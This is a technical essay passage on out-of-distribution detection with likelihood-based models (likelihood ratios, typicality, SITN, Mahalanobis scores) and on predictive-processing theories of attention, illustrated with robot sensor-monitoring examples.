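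$$P(R^*) - c\,Q(R^*) \le P(R) - c\,Q(R),$$

which rearranges to $c\,[Q(R^*) - Q(R)] \ge P(R^*) - P(R) \ge 0$. No set with the same budget detects more.

The choice of denominator can matter a lot. In an invented example, a delivery robot's camera usually shows pavement, but the frame is plain grey when the robot sometimes faces a blank wall. A failing camera produces mostly grey frames.

| Frame | Working camera, $p$ | Failing camera, $q$ | $p/q$ |
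|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.0 |
| Plain grey | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Snow | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Glare | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.0 |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a likelihood threshold flags the two rarest kinds of frame, snow and glare, and catches 5% of the failing camera's output. At the same false-alarm rate, a threshold on the likelihood ratio flags grey frames instead and catches 85% of that output.

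Nobody knows $q$ for situations an agent has never met. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the reason for avoiding ratio tests. A plain density threshold has the same problem, since it amounts to assuming that $q$ is uniform. Corrections either use a better estimate of $q$ in the denominator or change the test.

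### Four repairs

The first guess came from genetics. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a model on DNA sequences from known bacteria and asked whether low likelihood could pick out bacteria that scientists discovered later. The AUROC was only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which varies between bacteria from 16.5% to 75% but is often similar in related groups. So the researchers trained a second model on the same sequences after randomly changing some of the letters, typically 10% to 20%. This destroys the patterns specific to known bacteria and leaves the general composition, or background, for the second model to learn. The score is

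$$\log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x),$$

where $\theta_0$ marks the background model. Suppose a familiar sequence scores −300 nats under the main model and −330 under the background model, while an unfamiliar one scores −290 and −292. Raw likelihood favours the unfamiliar sequence, but the ratio favours the familiar one by 30 to 2.

Ren and colleagues report large gains over raw likelihood on images and the best results of any method tested on their genome data. But the background cancels only if both models predict it equally well. The method also requires choosing a corruption rate, which they tuned on unfamiliar data other than the test set, such as greyscale CIFAR-10 images when testing on house numbers. They found that simulated data also worked for tuning.

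Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, needed no second model. They observed that an image's likelihood under a model trained on CIFAR-10 closely followed the size of the compressed image file, with a correlation stronger than −0.9. A lossless compressor is itself a crude probability model, because a file of $L$ bits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-L}$. Their score uses the compressor as the denominator:

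$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x),$$

with both terms in bits per dimension and a high score meaning unfamiliar. A plain image is cheap for the model but also cheap for the compressor, so it loses its advantage. For a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against house numbers rose from 0.083 to 0.950. Against CIFAR-100, which contains similar small photographs of other kinds of object, a PixelCNN++ model improved only from 0.526 to 0.535. Compression corrects for simplicity, and these two collections hardly differ in it.

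The typicality test has no denominator. Nalisnick and colleagues took a batch of $M$ inputs and measured how far their average surprisal lies from the model's entropy $H$, in either direction:

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right|.$$

They estimated $H$ as the average surprisal of the training images, and set the threshold by drawing many batches of held-out familiar images. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. The test failed when unfamiliar images had the same average surprisal as familiar ones. Even with 150 images per batch, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches. A model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR images almost the same likelihoods as faces, and the average surprisal of the CIFAR images was even closer to $H$ than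 that of held-out faces.

Successive camera frames are nearly identical, so if an agent used its last ten as a batch, their average likelihood would vary almost as much as a single frame's. A threshold set using batches of independent images would then raise too many false alarms.

Kamkari and colleagues used their explanation of the paradox to build a detector with two thresholds. It flags an input if its density is low, or if its density is high but its local intrinsic dimension is low. For a flow, they estimated that dimension by counting the directions in which a small change to $z$ changes the image by more than a set amount. They also tested the two ratio-type repairs on the same flows. The table gives AUROCs, with the training collection named first.

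| Score | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | CIFAR-10 / faces | House numbers / CIFAR-10 | House numbers / faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Background-model ratio | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 | 0.099 |
| Compressed-size correction | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 | 0.639 |
| Likelihood and intrinsic dimension | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 | 0.996 |

The last two columns show the pairs on which plain likelihood already worked, which papers on corrections had often left out. Both older corrections did much worse on these pairs than plain likelihood. Ren and colleagues designed the background ratio with models that predict one pixel or letter at a time, so the change of model may have hurt its results. The bottom row also somewhat overstates the detector's performance. Many combinations of its two thresholds give the same false-alarm rate, and the AUROC is based on the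 best of them, which an operator could not identify without unfamiliar examples.

A poorly chosen denominator in a likelihood ratio can also make detection worse. When Bomatter and colleagues trained a flow on celebrity faces, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.179 for detecting house numbers. Subtracting each image's PNG file size from its negative log-likelihood, both in bits, lowered the AUROC to 0.077. This means that in about 92% of pairs of one face and one house number, the flow saved more bits relative to PNG on the house number than on the face.

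### Plain likelihood on tables of numbers

The strongest evidence for using likelihood without correction comes from data with far fewer dimensions than images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* compares a simple flow with 13 other detectors on all 47 tabular datasets in a public collection. The flow had the highest mean AUROC, at 0.8575, and the runner-up had 0.8363. More elaborate flows did no better overall.

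The paper also defines a "counterintuitive" failure, because a low AUROC might only mean that a dataset is hard. Likelihood fails in this sense if more than a fraction $\beta$ of the competing detectors beat it and the smallest margin among them exceeds $\gamma$. With $\beta$ between 8/13 and 12/13 and $\gamma$ between 0.3 and 0.6, none of the 47 datasets met the definition. Using the smallest margin is lenient, since one detector that barely beats the flow is enough to rule out a failure. Using the largest margin would give the same result, though, because no detector beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any dataset. A bigger limitation for anyone running a monitor is that the definition is relative. On a dataset called yeast, the flow's AUROC was 0.465, worse than chance, but this didn't count as a failure because most of the other detectors were below chance too.

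One proposed explanation is that these datasets have few features, mostly fewer than 100. If anomalies have lower entropy than normal data in each feature, their likelihood advantage grows with the number of features. As predicted, detection improved when images were reduced to fewer components. For CIFAR-100 against house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. The other proposed explanation is that the features are weakly correlated, so a flow has less opportunity to gain likelihood by copying neighbouring values. By one estimate, the number of independent directions in which the data vary is about 39% to 81% of the number of features for the tabular datasets shown, but at most 2% of the number of pixel values for the four image collections in the study.

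Likelihood can fail even on low-dimensional data. Suppose normal readings are independent and Gaussian with variance 1, and a fault reduces the variance to 0.25. Even with a perfect density model, an alarm triggered by low likelihood has an AUROC of 0.30 for one reading, 0.20 for two and 0.02 for ten. Most of the tabular anomalies are presumably not like this, or the flow would have failed more often. But some machine faults are like this. For example, sensors that freeze near their usual values produce readings with higher likelihood than typical normal readings.

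Plain likelihood is thus a sensible first choice for an agent whose monitor reads telemetry, such as motor currents, joint angles and battery voltage, provided the alarm also covers readings that are too unsurprising. The format of the data also matters, because one simultaneous reading from each of 20 sensors makes a small table, but 100 successive readings from each make 2,000 strongly correlated numbers, which is much closer to an image.

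Embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a trained network summarises an image or text, gave mixed results. The flow beat the other deep detectors on nine of ten embedding datasets. Its AUROC was 0.953 for CIFAR-10, but 0.584 for house numbers and 0.501 for a collection of film reviews. These scores are not inverted like those seen with pixels, but a monitor with an AUROC of 0.501 is useless because it does about as well as chance. Replacing pixels with embeddings helps only if the embedding separates the cases the monitor has to tell apart.

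### Testing the noise

Bomatter and colleagues built a detector, Signal in the Noise (SITN), on their finding that flows turn unfamiliar images into atypical noise. If an image is familiar, the 3,072 numbers in its list $z$ should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each image therefore supplies a large sample, so the test needs no batch. SITN compares the distribution of the numbers with the normal curve. It also checks for repeating patterns by dividing the standard deviation of the power spectrum by its mean, which gives about 1 for pure noise and more when some frequencies dominate. The final score is whichever result is more extreme relative to familiar images.

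With a flow trained on faces, the method detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.656 for typicality. It did worse on CIFAR-10 against faces, with an AUROC of 0.671. It also raised false alarms on familiar photographs with large plain backgrounds, because the flow failed to turn those patches into proper noise.

Two of its three developers then tested SITN on medical recordings. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Each two-second input has 19 channels and 100 readings a second, or 3,800 values. They altered hospital recordings in ways that could happen by accident, such as using the wrong filter or plugging electrodes into the wrong sockets, and asked which scores could separate altered from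 unaltered recordings. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Alteration | Classifier's confidence | Likelihood | Typicality | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies above 15 Hz filtered out | 0.511 | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.990 |
| Sampling rate doubled | 0.383 | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.526 | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.942 |
| Frequencies below 2 Hz filtered out | 0.514 | 0.475 | 0.504 | 0.604 |

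Raw likelihood fails as badly on sensor recordings smoothed by filtering out the high frequencies as it does on images of house numbers. A typicality test corrects that failure but does worse than likelihood on recordings with shuffled channels, where surprisal rises as expected for unfamiliar data. Long windows of sensor data can evidently have the same problem as photographs.

Unlike most work on these detectors, the benchmark also measured how detection affected accuracy on the task. A classifier that labelled recordings as normal or abnormal was right 80.5% of the time on unaltered data. Accuracy fell to 67.5% when the test set also included a copy of each recording with the sampling rate doubled. Withholding an answer whenever SITN raised an alarm brought accuracy back to 80.7%, but only 49.5% of cases were answered, about the share that was unaltered. Withholding answers when the classifier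 had low confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%. Within the unaltered recordings, however, low confidence predicted errors well, while SITN was informative only for its most extreme 1% of scores. Using both raised accuracy on the mixed set to 84.1%, with answers for 43.7% of cases. These percentages would not carry over to practice, because half the test recordings were altered and a hospital would presumably see far fewer. SITN would probably still be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and classifier confidence better at detecting hard ones.

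### Testing denoisers and pretrained representations

Diffusion models are trained to remove noise from familiar images, so their reconstruction error offers another possible signal, with a higher error suggesting an unfamiliar image. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) explains why this error can be inverted too, so that it is lower for unfamiliar images. Suppose familiar inputs are all either −1 or +1, and the unfamiliar input is 0. Heavy noise hides which of the two values a familiar input started from, so the denoiser's best answer is close to 0. That answer is almost exactly right for the unfamiliar input but off by about 1 for the familiar ones. The denoiser's output is also most sensitive near the midpoint, where a small change in the input makes one of the values more likely than the other. DUO therefore also measures how strongly the network's internal features respond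 to small changes in the input.

Across 12 pairs of image collections, DUO had a mean AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.701 for typicality. The compressed-size correction averaged 0.576, slightly less than the 0.584 of the uncorrected diffusion likelihood. DUO did poorly on one pair, where its AUROC was only 0.544 with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and faces as the unfamiliar data.

The highest scores come from a simpler change. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, passed images through DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network, and fitted a single Gaussian to the embeddings $z$ of familiar images. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

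$$(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean embedding and $\Sigma$ the covariance. Apart from a constant and a factor of two, this is the surprisal of $z$ under the Gaussian. In other words, it is Bishop's density threshold in new coordinates. It averaged 0.991 over six pairs of small-image collections, and 0.970 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, which had defeated typicality and file size.

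They also tried a typicality score that needs no density value. It divides the squared slope of the log-density by its curvature, both estimated by a small diffusion model trained on the embeddings. For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, this ratio is $\lVert z\rVert^2/d$, which is about 1 for typical samples and 0 at the centre, where the density is highest. With the largest DINOv3 network tested, the typicality score performed almost exactly as well as the Mahalanobis distance. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of test. On two harder sets of images that resemble the familiar ones, the Mahalanobis score averaged 0.707 with the smallest network and 0.887 with the largest.

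The approach also works on text. With embeddings from the language model Qwen3-4B, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.903 for recognising requests outside an assistant's known range of tasks. The diffusion-based score did about as well and took 5.4 milliseconds, so a system could reject or redirect a request before the model starts replying.

These results still depend on some knowledge of unfamiliar data. A network pretrained on a broad range of images has very probably learned features that distinguish faces, digits and animals. Much of the data that a benchmark calls unfamiliar is therefore new only relative to the data used to fit the Gaussian. There is less reason to expect an AUROC of 0.99 for a robot with an unusual sensor, or for one in surroundings that the pretraining hardly covered.

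### The condition for a useful correction

For scores that use a ratio, the requirement can be exact. Let $r$ be the designer's guess at the unfamiliar distribution $q$, and suppose the model of the familiar distribution $p$ is perfect. The corrected score is $\log r(x) - \log p(x)$, with high values meaning unfamiliar. Its average over unfamiliar inputs minus its average over familiar ones is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,r) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,r).$$

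The correction ranks the two groups correctly on average only if this is positive, so $r$ must not fit the unfamiliar data too badly. If $r = q$, the last term vanishes and the order is always right. If $r$ is uniform, the score reduces to plain likelihood, which ranks the groups in the wrong order when the unfamiliar data are simple enough. A positive value doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. In the failing-camera example, plain likelihood meets the condition but catches only 5% of the bad frames within the budget.

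Tests without a denominator similarly require unfamiliar inputs to differ from familiar ones in the quantity they measure. Nalisnick and colleagues show that their test can fail however large the batch if the typical set of the unfamiliar data lies inside that of the model. Engineers can check either requirement for faults they can simulate, such as a grey camera frame or a wrong filter setting, but they had no comparable sample of police operations for checking a delivery robot.

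## Does the brain use surprise to direct attention, and could a machine copy it?

People also encounter situations that nothing has prepared them for, and they often notice that something is wrong. Predictive processing (or predictive coding), an influential theory in neuroscience, attributes part of this ability to a different correction from those tried on likelihood. According to the theory, the brain weights each discrepancy between prediction and signal by how reliable it expects the signal to be, so a small discrepancy in a clear signal can matter more than a large one in a noisy signal.

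### Perception as prediction

The theory's best-known advocates are Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, and the philosophers Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy. They propose that each level of the cortex predicts the activity of the level below. The lower level sends back only the prediction error, the part of its activity that the prediction missed, and the higher level revises its prediction until little error remains. In their account, a person sees this final prediction, whereas in the older account the brain assembles a scene from details that arrive from the eyes.

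Hohwy goes further and calls perception, action and attention "three different ways of doing the very same thing", a claim that Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole (2017), in *Attention in the predictive mind*, quote in order to dispute it. The single thing is the reduction of what Friston calls free energy:

$$F = -\ln p(s \mid m) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(x)\,\|\,p(x \mid s, m)\bigr).$$

Here $s$ is the sensory input, $m$ is the organism's model of the world, $x$ is the hidden causes of the input, and $q$ is the organism's current belief about those causes. The first term is surprisal. The second measures how far the belief is from the best one the model allows, and it can't be negative. Free energy is therefore never below surprisal, and *The free-energy principle* (Friston, 2010) defines it as this upper bound. An organism can lower free energy by changing its beliefs, which is perception, or by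 changing its input, which is action.

Some prediction errors come from noise, and a brain that revised its beliefs after every flicker would soon believe nonsense. This is where precision comes in, the inverse of a signal's expected variance. Brown and Friston (2013), in *The functional anatomy of attention*, give the general form, in which each level of the hierarchy multiplies its error by a precision. With a single level, the estimate $\mu$ changes over time as

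$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = \Pi_s\,(s - \mu) + \Pi_m\,(m - \mu),$$

where $m$ now stands for the value expected from above, and $\Pi_s$ and $\Pi_m$ are the precisions of the signal and the expectation. The estimate settles at their weighted average:

$$\mu = \frac{\Pi_s\, s + \Pi_m\, m}{\Pi_s + \Pi_m}.$$

Suppose someone climbing a staircase expects the next step to be 20 cm high, but it looks 26 cm high. In daylight, the visual signal might be four times as precise as the expectation, and the estimate settles at 24.8 cm. In near darkness, the signal might have a quarter of the expectation's precision, and the estimate settles at 21.2 cm, although the discrepancy is still 6 cm. The estimate approaches its final value at a rate of $\Pi_s + \Pi_m$, the sum of the two precisions, so it settles four times as fast in daylight as in the dark.

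Feldman and Friston (2010), in *Attention, Uncertainty, and Free-Energy*, propose that attention is the process of inferring precision, meaning how reliable signals are. In their account, attending to something means expecting reliable signals from it and therefore giving more weight to its prediction errors.

### An arrow and a target

The standard illustration is a task devised by the psychologist Michael Posner. A person looks at the centre of a screen, an arrow points left or right, and a target appears, usually on the side the arrow indicated. People respond faster after a correct (valid) cue than after a wrong (invalid) one. *Visual attention* explains that including trials with an uninformative cue lets researchers measure how much a valid cue speeds up responses separately from how much an invalid cue slows them down.

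In Feldman and Friston's simulations, the precision of the input depends on the state of the world, and the arrow is evidence about that state. If the arrow points right, the simulated brain predicts precise signals from the right and raises the gain there. A target on the right then produces strongly weighted errors, which quickly revise the belief that the screen is empty. If the target appears on the left instead, its errors get a low weight, so evidence builds up slowly and the response is late. Eventually, when no belief that fits the cue can explain the remaining error, higher levels revise both the belief about the target's location and the precisions, and the gain shifts to the left.

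This sequence matches recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Targets on the wrong side evoke slightly weaker early responses, as expected from low gain. They also evoke a stronger late response, the P3b, which Brown and Friston link to the later revision. Ransom and Fazelpour, who criticize the theory in *Three Problems for the Predictive Coding Theory of Attention*, agree that it works well for attention to a place.

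### A test with magnetic recordings

Brown and Friston looked for the change in gain itself, using magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's weak magnetic fields from outside the head. Fourteen people pressed a button as soon as a white circle appeared in a lower corner of a screen. An arrow came first, and the circle followed 50 to 400 milliseconds later. The arrow pointed to the correct corner in 66% of trials, to the wrong one in 17%, and both ways in the rest. For circles on the left, the average response took 333 milliseconds after a correct arrow and 355 after a wrong one. The difference was almost the same for circles on the right.

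Sensors outside the skull can't measure the gain of a particular type of cell, so Brown and Friston built a simulation of eight brain regions, four on each side, and adjusted its connections until it reproduced the recordings. In the simulation, superficial pyramidal cells, which send signals from lower to higher visual areas, also inhibit themselves. Weaker self-inhibition means higher gain, and the researchers used gain as a stand-in for precision.

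They then asked which parts of the simulation had to differ between valid and invalid trials. The candidates were the gain in visual areas, the gain in the parietal cortex further up the hierarchy, and how strongly higher areas adjust the gain of lower ones. Allowing or forbidding each difference gives eight models. The best one had differences in visual gain and top-down adjustment, but not in parietal gain. If all eight were equally plausible beforehand, the researchers could be more than 80% confident that parietal differences were unnecessary.

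The fitted gains also changed in the predicted order. When the arrow had wrongly pointed right, gain started slightly higher on the side of the brain that handles the right of the screen. About 120 milliseconds after the target appeared on the left, gain on the other side rose steeply and peaked just before 200 milliseconds. This was the largest change in either condition.

The test has some serious limitations. Targets on the right produced much smaller differences in the recordings, and the fitting procedure failed on them, so all of these results come from targets on the left. The researchers also averaged the recordings over all participants, so the comparison can't show how many individuals have the pattern. They consider it more than likely that other models would explain the data as well or better.

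A more basic limitation is that all eight models assume the pyramidal cells carry prediction error, so comparing them tests where the gain changes but reveals little about what the amplified signal represents. Physiologists already knew that attention multiplies the responses of visual neurons, and a theory in which those neurons carry ordinary sensory signals could include the same gain control. The experiment is good evidence that cues change gain in roughly the way the prediction-error theory needs, but weaker evidence for the rest of that theory.

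Results from another task were mixed. In *Active inference and oculomotor pursuit*, people followed with their eyes a target whose motion was noisy in some conditions. The precisions changed by a factor of roughly 60, while no other fitted parameter changed by more than a factor of 14. But the researchers had expected noise to lower the precision of beliefs about the motion and leave sensory precision unchanged, whereas people seemed to attend more closely to both the sensory signal and the motion.

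### Surprisal, changed beliefs and novelty

Prediction error is one of several quantities that people call surprise. Itti and Baldi (2009), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, argue that an observation should count as surprising only if it changes what the observer believes. If $P(M)$ is the observer's belief about which model $M$ of the world is right, and $P(M \mid D)$ is the belief after seeing data $D$, then Bayesian surprise is the divergence between the two:

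$$S(D) = \sum_M P(M \mid D)\,\log_2\frac{P(M \mid D)}{P(M)}.$$

Surprisal and Bayesian surprise can rank two events in opposite orders. Drawing any one of 1,024 numbered balls at random has a surprisal of 10 bits, but if the observer is already certain that the draw is fair, the result changes no beliefs and the Bayesian surprise is zero. Now suppose that a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and it lands tails. Tails had a probability of 1/4, so its surprisal is only 2 bits, but the observer now knows that the coin is fair, so the Bayesian surprise is 1 bit.

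Human gaze seems to follow both surprisal and changes in belief to some degree. *Human visual exploration reduces uncertainty about the sensed world* (Mirza, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reports Itti and Baldi's finding that people look towards areas of high surprisal, but are drawn most strongly to areas that change their beliefs most. In Mirza and colleagues' own experiment, people classified a scene by uncovering its four quadrants one at a time with their eyes. Models in which people chose the most informative quadrant had substantial support, but the researchers also had to include fixed habits, such as scanning from left to right as in reading, to explain where people looked.

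Bayesian surprise would be useful for a monitor because pure noise wouldn't keep it high, as it does surprisal. But it depends on the system having a suitable alternative hypothesis to switch to. Suppose an agent gives a probability of one in a billion to the hypothesis that its camera is faulty. It then sees something that would be certain if the camera were faulty and would have a probability of 1/1,024 if it were working. The surprisal is 10 bits, but the Bayesian surprise is only about nine millionths of a bit, because the agent is still almost sure that the camera works. If the agent has no hypothesis about faulty cameras, the observation can't move its beliefs towards one.

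*Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) defines novelty in terms of memory, so a thing is novel if the observer has never experienced it. Surprise instead requires an expectation that turns out wrong. A colleague who turns up on a beach abroad is surprising but not novel. The paintings in a museum are novel to a first-time visitor, but they don't surprise the visitor, who expected to see unknown paintings. Barto and colleagues also consider it a mistake to identify novelty with statistical outliers, as Bishop's density threshold does. Unfamiliarity, as OOD detection defines it, is closer to novelty than to surprise, so evidence that surprise guides attention doesn't directly show that surprise detects unfamiliar situations.

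Attention doesn't simply increase with surprisal either. In *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022) showed five monkeys animations in which objects popped up from three boxes. A simple model counted how often each object had appeared and used the counts to calculate the surprisal of every event. For instance, if the model starts with one imaginary appearance for each box and the first four events all come from one box, a fifth event from that box has a surprisal of 0.49 bits, while a switch to a particular other box has a surprisal of 2.81 bits. The monkeys received water every 1.5 seconds wherever they looked, so watching earned them no extra reward.

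The monkeys were more likely to look away after very predictable events and after very surprising ones. They also shifted their gaze fastest to events of intermediate surprisal, a pattern all five monkeys showed. Human infants behave similarly. The look-away pattern depends on how one calculates surprisal, however. It disappeared when the model also accounted for the preceding object and the researchers controlled for other factors, such as the distance between successive objects. Wu and colleagues suggest that moderate surprise marks what an animal can learn most from. If so, this kind of attention serves a different purpose from an alarm, which should still respond to the most surprising events.

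### Attention without a change in reliability

Some forms of attention are difficult to explain by expected precision. Ransom and colleagues discuss a 1975 experiment in which Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen used half-silvered mirrors to show two films in the same part of a viewer's visual field. One showed a hand-clapping game and the other a ball game. Viewers could easily follow either film while ignoring the other, and could switch at will. Prediction explains why the films don't merge, since a hypothesis about one game predicts little of the other. The switch is much harder to explain, because the films share a location and neither becomes more reliable when a viewer decides to watch it.

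A related problem arises when someone searches for an object, such as lost keys. If the searcher tests the hypothesis "this is my keyset" on whatever is in view, everything except the keys will produce a large error. Ransom and Fazelpour argue that if attention goes to large and reliable errors, it should therefore go to everything except the keys. In a reply published with their paper, Hohwy says that the searcher gives more weight to errors about key-like features, which reduces the weight on all others because the weights must sum to one. He adds that the conflict between damped but persistent errors may explain why finding Waldo in a crowded picture is so tiring.

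Hohwy's reply addresses distraction by other objects, but it assumes that the searcher has already selected the right features. It also has to assume that raising one precision lowers the others. This is true of the weights in an average, which sum to one, as in the staircase example, but precisions are inverse variances, and one can rise without lowering another.

The case that matters most for oversight is a person walking past a house whose Doberman is in the yard one time in twenty and rushes the fence when it is. The walker checks the yard every time. Ransom and Fazelpour point out that the walker doesn't expect a signal from the yard, let alone a precise one, and looks because being startled is so unpleasant. Hohwy answers that someone who knew the dog came out only every twentieth day would have no reason to look on the other nineteen. If the dog's habits are uncertain, he says, that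 uncertainty is itself a reason to keep watch, and the theory can represent it at a higher level.

This reply assumes that the dog appears on a schedule rather than by chance. Suppose the walker knows that the dog has a 5% chance of appearing each day, independently of other days. The walker has nothing left to learn about the dog's habits, but checking still makes sense. If a glance means a loss of 1 unit and a fright a loss of 100, not looking has an expected loss of 5. Hohwy also allows that an agent can learn that missing a mad dog leads to a large loss, and can come to prefer false alarms. That is surely right, but then the loss explains why the agent checks. The inverse variance of a signal contains no information about loss, so a designer who copied only the precision weighting would leave loss out.

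In a later paper, *The Many Faces of Attention* (2020), Ransom and Fazelpour argue that precision weighting also occurs where attention doesn't follow it. In the McGurk effect, for example, seeing a speaker's lips changes the syllable a listener hears. The brain evidently weights sight against sound, but attention doesn't shift as the theory would predict. In *Predictive Processing and Object Recognition*, Brogaard and Sørensen also object that people can recognise a familiar type of scene in about 36 milliseconds, using a rough outline that travels quickly from the visual cortex to the front of the brain. They argue that this outline allows the brain to form its first hypotheses, so it can't consist only of errors in earlier ones.

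The philosophers Ned Block and Susanna Siegel objected that the theory gets a known effect wrong. Attending to a faint striped pattern makes its contrast look stronger. They argued that the brain should register this unexpected extra contrast as an error and cancel it, which would abolish the effect. Hohwy replied that they had left out the prediction of precision. Attention amplifies the error from the stripes, and the brain accounts for the amplified error by concluding that the contrast is higher. Block and Siegel also objected that the theory offers no distinctive explanation of how attention changes the region to which a neuron responds. Hohwy argued that higher gain on a few of a neuron's inputs, at the expense of the rest, would shrink that region. He conceded that more specialised theories currently explain more of the evidence about attention, but defended the theory by pointing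 to the range of other things that prediction explains. His first reply seems to me to succeed as a reading of the theory, but it shows only that the theory can accommodate the effect, which is easier than predicting it.

If responses in the brain reflect prediction errors, the most expected stimuli should evoke the smallest responses. But Bowman, Filetti and colleagues (2013), in *Attention is more than prediction precision*, pointed to large responses to targets that appear often and are therefore predictable. Defenders of the prediction-error account can answer that the brain weights errors by their expected precision, and that people expect precise signals from targets. An error of 0.2 with a precision of 10 gives a weighted error of 2, which is larger than an error of 1 with a precision of 1. But this explanation can fit any result if researchers may choose the precision after seeing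 the response.

Bowman, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Is predictive coding falsifiable?*, found a way to limit this freedom. In their simulated neurons, higher precision made responses larger. It also made them earlier and higher in frequency, for much the same reason that the staircase estimate settles faster in daylight. If an expected stimulus produced a large response that was neither earlier nor higher in frequency, that would therefore count against the explanation. Lao-Rodríguez, Cacciato-Salcedo and Malmierca (2026), in *The predictive processing embodied in brain conditions*, still warn that theories of mental illness become hard to refute when researchers infer precision from symptoms alone. They see progress in independent measures such as pupil size, though none measures precision directly.

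Bowman and colleagues also discuss a famous case in which people miss something very surprising. Viewers who count the passes between basketball players dressed in white often fail to notice someone in a black gorilla costume among them. To explain this in terms of precision, one has to assume that the task reduces the gain on black objects almost to zero, so that the error from the gorilla has no effect.

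### The dark room

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection that organisms that minimise surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston answers that a dark room has low sensory entropy, $H(s)$, because little changes there, but free energy concerns $H(s \mid m)$, the average surprise relative to the organism's own model. An animal whose model predicts food, company and daylight will find the room very surprising and leave, while some cave-dwelling species will be at home in it.

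Thornton, the information theorist, objects that this makes the principle close to true by definition, since a suitable model can make any behaviour unsurprising. Friston accepts the tautology and compares it to natural selection, where the survivors are by definition the fit. Clark agrees that the room is not a counterexample, but says that how much of the human mind the principle explains is still an empirical question. Others have replied that agents leave the room because they optimistically expect information and benefits outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* rejects this reply, because an agent would have entered the room with the same kind of optimism.

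Friston's answer works only if the model gives the dark room a low probability, and the image models discussed earlier do not. For the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, a uniform shade, the visual equivalent of a dark room, was far less surprising than photographs like those it was trained on. A robot that acted to minimise this kind of surprise could do so by covering its camera. Training a machine on a rich environment therefore doesn't reliably give it whatever keeps animals from seeking out dark rooms.

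### Weighting errors in a machine

What precision weighting can offer a machine is easiest to see with two sensors. Suppose a robot predicts its distance from a wall and compares the prediction with readings from a sonar and a laser. From past data, engineers know the usual spread of the errors. If errors are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, an error $e$ has the surprisal

$$-\ln p(e) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi + \ln\sigma + \frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

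The precision-weighted squared error is $e^2/\sigma^2$, which appears in the last term.

| | Sonar | Laser |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 3 cm | 1 cm |
| Expected standard deviation | 3 cm | 0.5 cm |
| Surprisal | 2.52 nats | 2.23 nats |
| Weighted squared error | 1 | 4 |
| Chance of an error at least this large | 32% | 4.6% |

The sonar has the larger error and the higher surprisal, although its reading is ordinary. The laser reading is the one worth investigating, but only the weighted error ranks it first. Surprisal ranks the sonar first because the term $\ln\sigma$ adds 1.10 nats to every sonar reading and subtracts 0.69 from every laser reading. This term also depends on units. If the laser reported millimetres, its surprisal would rise to 4.53 nats and exceed the sonar's, while its weighted error would still be 4.

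Another way to remove the term is to subtract each sensor's average surprisal, as the typicality test does with a model's entropy. The sonar averages 2.52 nats, so its reading is exactly as surprising as usual. The laser averages 0.73 nats, so its reading is 1.5 nats above its average.

Engineers have used this weighting since long before anyone proposed it as a theory of attention. The Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking things like the position of an aircraft, predicts each measurement, observes it, and corrects its estimate by a fraction of the difference. This fraction, the Kalman gain, is larger when the measurement is more reliable, and *Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference* likens the brain's supposed weighting of errors to it. The difference itself is called the innovation, $\nu$. The filter also computes the covariance $S$ that the innovation should have, which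 combines the uncertainty of the prediction with the noise of the sensor. The innovation test uses

$$\nu^\top S^{-1}\nu.$$

If the filter's model is right and its errors are Gaussian, this number follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per measurement. An engineer who accepts false alarms on 5% of steps would set the threshold at 3.84 for one sensor and 5.99 for two. The laser's score of 4 would trigger an alarm on its own, but if the two sensors' errors are independent, their combined score is 5 and a joint test would not trigger one. Adding sensors to a test can therefore hide a fault in one of them.

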